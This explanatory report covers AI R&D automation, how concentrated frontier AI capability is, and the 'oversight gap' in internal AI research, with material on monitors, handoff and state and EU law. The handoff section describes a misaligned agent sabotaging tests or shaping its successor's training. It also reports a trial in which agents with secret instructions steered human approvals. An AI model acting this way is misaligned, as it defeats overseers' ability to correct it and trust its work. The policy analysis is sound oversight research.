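Alan Chan and several colleagues proposed a fuller set of measurements in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* in March 2026, before most of these figures came out. They are particularly concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight automated research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap by producing more code than people can review, or by leaving researchers without the hands-on knowledge to spot mistakes. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive logs and companies can monitor them constantly, which employees would not accept for themselves.

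| Proposed indicator | What it could reveal | What companies have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Anthropic's repeated tests, including one on speeding up training code |
| Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think they are | Anthropic's March poll; OpenAI's November report covers researchers' views |
| Researchers' use of time | Which work people have handed over | Covered in OpenAI's November report |
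| Share of spending that goes on capital | Whether machines are replacing staff | OpenAI's comparison of agent use with labour costs |
| Distribution of computing power | Whether research is getting more of the chips | Covered in Anthropic's September measures |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still decide | General statements that they do |
| Attempts by AI to subvert control | Whether agents obey their limits | Accounts of individual incidents |

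Companies have published more about how much they use AI than about who makes decisions and what goes wrong. That is partly because use is easier to count, and it is also a more flattering subject for a company that sells agents. The figures can be dramatic. In the training-code test, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these speed-ups would not occur in real training.

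Disclosure improved during the autumn. On 18 November, OpenAI published a second report, with sections on researchers' time, experiments and its own version of the Epoch index. That month it also published its pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text before the later stages of training. In December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave Anthropic's equivalent figures, which Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, presented as a response in kind to OpenAI. Companies rarely share such data, and the exchange suggests that what they consider too sensitive to publish depends partly on what their competitors have already published.

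Even so, Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, called reporting of the main indicators "incomplete and uneven" in their September paper on intelligence explosions. To estimate the returns to research effort, they most want a breakdown of research spending into staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. The March paper suggests that governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry. That would protect trade secrets, but industry totals could not show whether one company was pulling ahead.

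### How early insiders get new models

The best tools reach insiders first. The March poll shows that Anthropic's staff already had Mythos Preview by then, and the company's charts separate "internal access" to the model from its release. The lead was long enough for Anthropic to collect separate success rates for staff using it. METR needed the date each model became available to most employees, because release dates would have left out the models that Anthropic never released. Outsiders can catch up with those models only when something as good comes out.

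Measuring only released models can hide a change of pace. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump in otherwise unchanged progress. He reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks companies run their AI with something like 10,000 times the computing power ordinary users have. That is a loose guess, but with more computing power, staff can do more than customers even with the same model.

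No single figure measures how long the lead lasts, but the delay before outsiders learn about new models is easier to date. METR published its review of the 15 July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old pace, they advanced about as much in those weeks as they once did in seven months. Other outsiders learned less than METR did.

Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. If she is right, universities and start-ups can't make up for an older model by hiring more staff. They can rent the latest released models, but some of these have limits that the internal versions may lack, such as the restrictions on frontier AI research that Anthropic built into Fable 5.

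Early access separates the frontier companies from everyone else more clearly than it separates them from one another, since OpenAI and Google have unreleased models of their own. The gap between METR's 1.9 for Anthropic and its 1.4 for all developers doesn't establish that Anthropic is pulling away from its competitors. METR's explanations for the gap are about how well the index measures Anthropic's models, and the comparison probably left out competitors' unreleased models. Finding out would require measuring OpenAI and Google from the inside, as METR measured Anthropic, over the same months and with the same tests.

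## How far AI capability is concentrated today

Nobody outside OpenAI and Google can yet say whether Anthropic is pulling away from them. Public data show how released models, computing power and open research are distributed across the industry, and the degree of concentration differs among the three. Three to six companies share the lead in released models, and their ranking changes every few months. Those companies probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, but two of them account for most of the large contracts for additional computing power.

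### The companies at the front

The Arena leaderboard ranks models by popularity. Users ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Anthropic had a rating of 1,503 in March 2026, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, followed by the Chinese companies Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424). By the chess formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time, and to DeepSeek's about 61%.

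Leaderboard positions change often. OpenAI led for more than a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in March 2024. Since then, according to MUFG's *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026), the margins among the top ten have often been too small to be statistically significant. Some of the changes are therefore probably noise.

Epoch AI's index separates the models more clearly. On this index, the lead passed between OpenAI and Google four times in less than four months: to Google with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, to OpenAI in December, to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI in March. However, OpenAI's best December score was only 0.7 points higher than Google's, and each score is uncertain by several points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic held the record by November 2026, with a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

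The two measures give different results for China. Fudan University's summary of the Stanford report describes Chinese and American models as repeatedly trading the lead since early 2025. On Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, never by less than four. The results probably differ because Arena voters mostly ask questions that several models answer well, while Epoch's index includes problems that only the strongest models can solve, which are a better guide to capability in AI research.

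The commercial lead has also changed hands. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) reports that OpenAI seemed secure in the lead until the autumn of 2025, when Google became the frontrunner, and that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales to businesses by the following spring. Still, the newsletter Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use but not download. This looks more like a small group of close rivals than a monopoly.

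### How far behind the open models are

Organizations outside the leading AI firms depend largely on open-weight models, so the lag between these and the best closed models is a rough measure of how quickly capability spreads. Epoch AI's researchers estimated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by taking the best open-weight model available and finding the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months. They counted an open model as level with the leading model if it won at least 5% of the comparisons when they resampled the test results. When they required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

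The average gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and counted the days since a public closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The top score on the index was 368, by Fable 5.2.

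The lag of open models depends on when one measures it. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and its lag grew by a day each day after that. Release-day figures therefore understate how far behind open models usually are, while Epoch's average includes the time between releases.

The gap has closed and reopened before. According to SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up*, DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. Stanford's report shows the gap reopening in 2025. Epoch's earlier estimate of the lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by its measure the lag has grown slightly.

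Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that open models are catching up with closed ones. It uses METR's measure of the longest task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla found that open models were about 4.4 months behind on this measure, but that their task length doubled every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but each trend is based on too few models for this to be a reliable forecast.

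Open models generally lag further behind on harder tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated comparison on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Epoch suspects that open-model developers tune their models more heavily to public tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* also found a longer lag in hacking skills than on the general index. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking at four to seven months.

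| Measure | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days (best American model: 177 days) |
| Mozilla, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

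These comparisons cover only models that the public can use. If a company works with a new model for two months before releasing it, its researchers are two months further ahead than the table shows. And, as the arithmetic of self-improvement showed, a steady lag in months would mean a widening gap in ability if progress sped up.

Models a few months behind the leading ones can still do a great deal. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

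### Who has the computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five frontier developers used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last column compares each estimate with the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents that Epoch thinks were running worldwide.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
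|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38% of the total. The world figure assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million chips were running, and the five used about half. Google and Meta also use chips for advertising and recommendations, and Google uses them for cloud customers, so the figures for their laboratories are the least certain. The rest of the world total most likely went to smaller AI developers, open-weight models and AI for other purposes, such as robotics and biology.

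Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from these companies and a few others. The laboratories' share matters less than it seems, partly because much of their computing serves customers. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between customers and research in 2025.

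Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The world's total stock tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's computing power quadrupled, as it had in 2024.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates what would happen if the leading labs' computing power kept growing faster than the world's. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world total and quadruple their computing power each year while the total triples. Their share would grow by a third a year, doubling in two and a half years and passing 80% in five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Epoch offers this as an illustration, and OpenAI's plans imply somewhat slower growth in electrical capacity through 2027.

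By one count, OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the AI computing contracts signed so far. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730 billion of contracts for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. Microsoft is third with $71 billion. The count comes from a small tracker, takes contracts at face value, including amounts the buyers may never use, and leaves out the chips that Google and Meta own. It is therefore a better guide to who rents computing power than to who will have the most of it.

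The same tracker classifies $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. They include deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft that require Anthropic to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the computers, though it can end a deal if the supplier seriously breaches the terms. Such contracts reserve computing capacity that a smaller company might have rented, and they put Anthropic at serious financial risk if its sales stop growing.

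AI computing power is divided more unevenly between countries than between companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies owned. Capability has spread much further than chips have, as Chinese developers make the best open-weight models and trail the leading American developers by months.

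### What spreads capability and what holds it in

Universities once built many of the best-known AI systems. Industry now accounts for more than 90% of notable models, according to Stanford HAI, and the most capable models are also the least transparent. Of 95 notable models in 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only four were fully open source, according to Fudan's summary. These figures count models, so they don't show how many researchers still work in universities. Stanford found that the number of AI publications was still growing. Companies can use academic ideas but share less and less of their own methods with academics.

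Employees still carry methods from one company to another. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Google had lost a series of leading researchers, including its chief scientist, while SpaceXAI and Meta were gaining ground. Such moves probably spread knowledge mostly among the frontier companies, because few other employers have the computing power to use it.

Distillation lets a follower learn from a leader's model without hiring anyone. The follower asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is usually cheaper than working out independently how to produce answers of that quality. Distillation passes on the stronger model's behaviour but not the research that produced it, so the follower may still not know how to make the next advance. Leaders can make distillation harder by restricting accounts or hiding the model's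 step-by-step reasoning, and outsiders cannot distil a model that its owner keeps for internal use.

Open weights spread capability most directly, and American companies help distribute Chinese open models. Two of them, Fireworks and Together, rent out access to some of these models, and Epoch used their services to test models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. American customers can therefore use a Chinese model without sending data to its developer. Low prices are also a strong attraction. Mozilla found an open model that scored two points below Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index at 30% of the price.

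Revenue has not spread as capability has. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Interconnects suggests this is because open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, but by then the best closed models are doing more valuable tasks. Open models therefore limit what the leaders can charge for older capabilities, but do not bring the followers much revenue to spend on further research.

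Open weights are only part of what is needed to rebuild a model. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable releases and found that none came with the data recipe, which is also required. The supply of open models also depends on companies that can stop providing them. Alibaba, which has released many open models, offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as paid services.

The cost of computing also keeps AI capability concentrated. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output grows about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply it grows three- to fourfold. Such a shortage puts universities and start-ups that rent by the hour at a disadvantage to companies with contracts for years ahead.

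### Two accounts of AI and market structure

Economists disagree about whether AI will make markets more concentrated, partly because they study different markets. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, study the firms that use AI. In their model, adopting AI has a fixed cost, and large firms adopt first because they can spread that cost over more sales. As AI gets cheaper, the large adopters produce more and gain market share, but smaller firms also start adopting and take some of it back. Concentration therefore rises until about 15% of firms use AI, then falls. They put the share of American firms using AI at about 18%, so they expect concentration to decline from now on.

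Their data loosely fit this pattern. They measured AI use in 88 industries by the share of job advertisements that asked for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales rose about 8 percentage points more in industries where the share of such advertisements rose one standard deviation more. They detected no relationship between 2019 and 2025. Job advertisements are a rough measure of AI use, since a firm can use a chatbot without hiring anyone to build one. The disappearance of the correlation also isn't evidence that concentration fell.

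The model's main limitation for frontier AI is its assumptions about suppliers. In the model, many AI producers each sell a slightly different product, and new ones enter whenever the profits cover the cost. They need data and energy, but the model leaves out chips. Firooz and colleagues can therefore be right about shops and factories even if AI itself comes from three companies. But three suppliers could charge more than many would, and some of the gains predicted for small adopters would go to the suppliers instead.

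In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) argues that the supply of AI is concentrated because companies improve AI by training larger models on more data with more computing power. Each round of investment brings in revenue, data and experience that help with the next, so the leaders' advantages build up and the cost of entry rises. He sees this concentration as a product of the technology, not a market failure that will correct itself. His argument is conceptual and depends on scale remaining the main source of progress.

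Moggi also doubts that high revenue per employee proves high productivity. Epoch estimates this figure at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any large listed technology company, and suggests that AI may have made their staff more productive. Moggi would attribute such figures largely to pricing power and control over scarce knowledge and infrastructure. Both explanations could be true, and revenue alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributes.

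The evidence on scale is mixed. The companies in the chip table have also built almost all the leading closed models, as Moggi would expect. But Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, with about a ninetieth of the computation that Epoch estimates xAI used for Grok 4 in 2025, and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, and Moonshot could draw on another half-year of other people's discoveries. So followers can apparently reach an old frontier with much less computation. Moggi's argument is stronger for companies trying to reach a new frontier first, because they also have to pay for all the experiments that fail.

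### New companies

So far, start-ups have been able to compete with giant companies at the frontier of AI, although Schumpeter expected giant companies to push out smaller ones and then the entrepreneur. Google already had far more money, researchers and chips when OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but OpenAI's laboratory probably had at least as much computing power available as Google's laboratory did.

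Meta's experience shows that money alone doesn't guarantee success in AI. It owned more AI computing power than OpenAI rented, and in 2025 it offered leading researchers enormous pay to join its new laboratory. A year later, a Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the frontier laboratories. Arrow's replacement effect may partly explain why established companies started late, since a chatbot competes with a search engine, but it doesn't explain why Meta struggled to catch up once it tried.

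The newcomers still depend on the older giants. OpenAI rents computing power mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, so Google supplies one of its closest rivals. In Schumpeter's terms, the start-ups have acted as entrepreneurs, while established companies have acted as capitalists, supplying the resources and collecting rent.

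xAI, founded in 2023, has had a stranger career. By March 2026 it stood second on the Arena leaderboard, but it is now part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. It also agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. A newcomer had built enough computing power to compete at the front and then found that some of it was worth more to a competitor.

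Entering the field costs far more than it used to. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. OpenAI's figures imply about 0.9 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt, so building enough computing capacity to match SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, would cost roughly $25 billion. A start-up could rent instead, but Anthropic's bill for Colossus suggests that renting is also expensive. Sutton expected only a few firms to survive under these conditions, whatever their incentives to innovate.

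New companies still appear in the cheaper part of the market. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes how the little-known American start-up Arcee AI began releasing an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters in January 2026. Thinking Machines, another start-up, released an open-weight model in July, according to the investor Tunguz. Its co-founder Lilian Weng has gone back to OpenAI, which shows that a large company can absorb part of a rival without buying it, in a way that would not appear in a count of acquisitions.

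Small companies can use copies of an open-weight model as automated researchers, but they still need chips for the experiments, and these models are a few months behind the most capable ones.

The youngest companies in Stanford's top tier as of March 2026, xAI and DeepSeek, were both founded in 2023. The absence of newer companies isn't yet evidence that start-ups can no longer catch up. Anthropic took about three years from its founding to reach the top of the Arena leaderboard, and xAI took about as long to reach second place. At that pace, start-ups founded in 2024 and 2025 would not reach the front until 2027 or 2028.

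## What outsiders can see and decide in AI research done in-house

A start-up that reached the frontier in 2027 would give customers another supplier, but the public would not necessarily learn more about how frontier companies do their research. Outsiders have mostly learned about AI systems when companies released them, and lawmakers have mostly written their rules around release. Automated research happens earlier, inside the company, on models that outsiders can't use.

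### How automation widens the oversight gap

In their March 2026 paper on measuring automation, Chan and colleagues define oversight of AI research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for example by checking results for errors. The oversight gap is the amount by which people's actual oversight falls short of what the research needs, which they call "oversight demand". Oversight also differs from the capacity for it, since a company may have the experts, time and tools to check a piece of work and still skip the check because it costs money or delays a launch.

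Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory's agents make 1,000 changes a week that someone ought to check. Staff could check 300 but check only 200, leaving 800 unchecked. More reviewers or better tools could cover 700 of those. Staff could already check the other 100, but that would take a change in the company's priorities or an order from a regulator.

Automated research needs more oversight because agents produce more work to check. If research speeds up, each decision to train a new model also leads to a bigger jump in ability, so mistakes matter more. Outsiders, however, lose most of their usual sources of information when a model stays in-house. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, academics test it and competitors study it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a model used only inside the company provides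 none of this information, so regulators depend on what the company tells them.

The public model that outsiders test may also differ from the one that does the research. Companies often let staff use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal model may be able to read private code, change experimental software or start training runs.

Employees are another source of information, and automation weakens that source too. A researcher can raise a problem in a meeting, resign or go to a regulator. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed an open statement on pacing the frontier. Even without layoffs, a researcher who directs fifty agents knows less about each experiment than one who runs it personally. Chan and colleagues warn that if companies cut their research staff sharply, a handful of people could end up deciding whether to develop dangerous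 capabilities.

AI agents already produce far more work than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, collects the companies' own figures. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Its AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50. This implies that the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' coding sessions went to further review.

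These figures count only dedicated safety reviews, not what researchers notice while working with their agents. The Anthropic figure also covers only its most-used internal platform. Even so, the gap is too large to close by hiring. Anthropic would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers to read 1% of 50 million transcripts at ten minutes each. Oversight therefore depends on the automated monitors, which may share blind spots with the agents they watch.

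Companies also have a reason to cut the human checks that remain. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. In a ten-day project at that rate, making the agents twice as fast saves one day, while halving the wait for people saves four. As agents get faster, the human steps take up a larger share of the total time, and a company that keeps those steps falls behind one that drops them.

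### What agents may decide without approval

Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual transfer of all AI research functions to agents "handoff". They divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it. Agents already do most of the work and a growing part of the review, while people still make the big decisions. Handoff would be complete once agents developed their successors without people directing, doing, reviewing or approving the work. Frontier companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028.

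One danger is a misaligned agent, which pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an agent could influence how the next model is trained or sabotage the tests meant to catch its faults, and each generation could pass its faults to the next. This could happen even if progress never accelerates on its own, so the danger doesn't depend on the disputed value of *r*.

They propose that companies report a standard set of measures to the government.

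| Question | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Do reviewers catch faults? | Share of deliberately planted faults that get past both AI monitors and people |
| How fast do people respond? | Time from an agent's action to the flag, the review and the fix |
| Who sets the direction of research? | Level of automation for each kind of task, and any line of research in which agents lead every task |
| What can agents use freely? | Computing power, training runs and tests available to them without human approval |
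| What must people approve? | List of decisions that the company will not delegate |
| Do people really decide? | Share of deliberately flawed proposals that they reject |
| Do the limits hold? | Every case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway |

Other fields already use planted faults as tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fake images of weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see whether staff notice them, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the tester knows but they don't. Doing the same in AI research would probably make reviewers look better than they are, since people and models both behave differently when they suspect a test. It would also show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. But no frontier company has published even this limited evidence about its human reviewers, although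 outside testers have checked some of the automated monitors.

Response time matters because an agent can keep working while people decide what to do. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. In a larger incident, if monitors raised 5,000 flags at once and staff reviewed 50 a week, they would need almost two years to clear them, though a company could presumably work much faster in an emergency.

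The averages that companies publish now, such as the 26% of Anthropic's work that Claude leads, could hide a single line of research in which agents lead every step. The measures of research direction would correct this weakness. A misaligned agent could do the most harm in a loop of that kind. The computing budget matters as well. An agent told to make one program run faster can do limited damage, but an agent with its own budget can test its own ideas and may choose research that the company never wanted.

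A list of the decisions that people must review and approve would be the easiest item to publish, and it would be new. In November 2026 Anthropic was considering a rule requiring this approval for certain decisions, but it had not said which ones.

Human approval can also become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some of those people would have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence. Still, managers often approve what their subordinates propose, and an agent that has read every experiment will usually know more than the person approving its proposal.

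Apollo Research has tested monitors for Anthropic and OpenAI and would probably gain work from such a standard, but its numbers come from the companies. The proposal's main practical weakness is that, unless an outsider took part, each company would plant its own faults and score its own results. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want independent or government assessors to check the reports.

### The law on internal use

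California was the first American state to cover internal use in a law on frontier AI. Under *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, a company owes the public a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. Large developers also have duties that apply earlier. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk from their own use of a model, including the risk that it evades their oversight. They must review these assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company and send the state a confidential summary every quarter. The attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that don't comply.

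Nobody has defined "extensively", so a company could argue that a model used by fifty researchers for a month is still an experiment. Kwon and Casper see a similar problem with changes between reports, because each company decides which changes are worth disclosing. A model could pass an assessment in January, then receive daily training and new tools throughout February without any single change being large enough to report. The share of Anthropic's work led by Claude rose from 1% to 26% in a period that two quarterly summaries would have covered.

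Under SB 53, California receives summaries without the test data behind them and has no independent way to check them. The public doesn't see the summaries because the law exempts them from the state's public records act. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An ordinary researcher who noticed something odd in an agent's work might not be protected.

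New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses almost the same wording as SB 53 on internal use. It adds a register of large developers, so the state knows which companies to ask, but it lacks SB 53's protection for whistleblowers. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

| Law | When internal use counts | What officials receive | Incident reports |
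|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Extensive" use, undefined | Confidential summary each quarter | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | "Extensive" use, undefined | Confidential summary each quarter, and registration every two years | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
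| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably once a company puts a system into service for its own use | General safety framework; detailed reports for models on the market | Serious incidents throughout a model's life |

The European rules take more interpretation. The EU AI Act covers systems a company puts into service "for own use", which seems to include internal use. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper, following a 2025 analysis by Pistillo, think this exemption would not cover a company speeding up development of its own commercial models. The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market. According to one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, a model built into a system that goes into service should count as on the market. Most internal research agents would then fall under the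 Act.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, have agreed to assess serious risks over a model's whole life. They must reassess a model when its abilities change materially, such as when it gains new tools, but they decide what counts as material. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect European officials to see only the company's general safety framework, because the detailed report is due when a model goes on the market. This seems to conflict with the recital, which would treat many internal models as already on the market, and the boundary remains untested. The argument also concerns systems used in the EU, while most frontier research takes place in the United States and Britain.

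Congress has not passed a law on the subject. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. But its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as release outside the developer's custody, so it would have little effect on a company that never released its model. Officials would also need to know that an internal model existed before they could ask for it. Kwon and Casper call this circular, because officials need the information to establish their authority to request it.

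The more prominent bill in 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with a developer's size, including risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would also give the secretary of commerce emergency powers. Another House bill, from August, would have the government monitor self-improving AI systems. According to Pistillo and colleagues, existing and proposed laws still mostly do not require companies to report how much research they have handed to agents.

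A federal law could reduce what outsiders know. Two of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had circulated a draft in June that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without passing equivalent rules, no American law would require companies to report on internal use.

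None of this seems likely to happen soon. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) points out that any bill from the Congress elected in November must survive a presidential veto. Londono was writing for the Cato Institute, which favours light regulation.

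### Voluntary checks and their limits

The White House has relied on promises instead of legislation. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and give an independent committee of its board responsibility for the results. These controls apply during training as well as deployment, so on paper they cover more of a company's in-house research than most laws do. But the auditors report to the company's own board, and the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)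 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

The government also tests some models itself. In May its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before public release, sometimes with reduced safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Such testing is of little use for a model that a company uses internally for months and never releases.

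Another voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models followed a June executive order, and the administration kept its text private. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Secrecy about the models may be reasonable, but the public cannot judge even what the government has asked for if the framework is secret too.

Outside evaluators see more than the public does, but on terms the company sets. Anthropic could redact METR's assessment, and the two sides dropped a planned check of how much computing power went to safety work. METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in October, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

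Companies' own safety policies have the same weakness, because the company decides when a threshold applies. In its amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

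The 14-day rule is unusual because it restricts internal use, which most laws barely regulate. It is also short, and Anthropic can drop it at any time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues during the delay. A company acting alone also has to weigh each week of restraint against what its competitors will do in that time.

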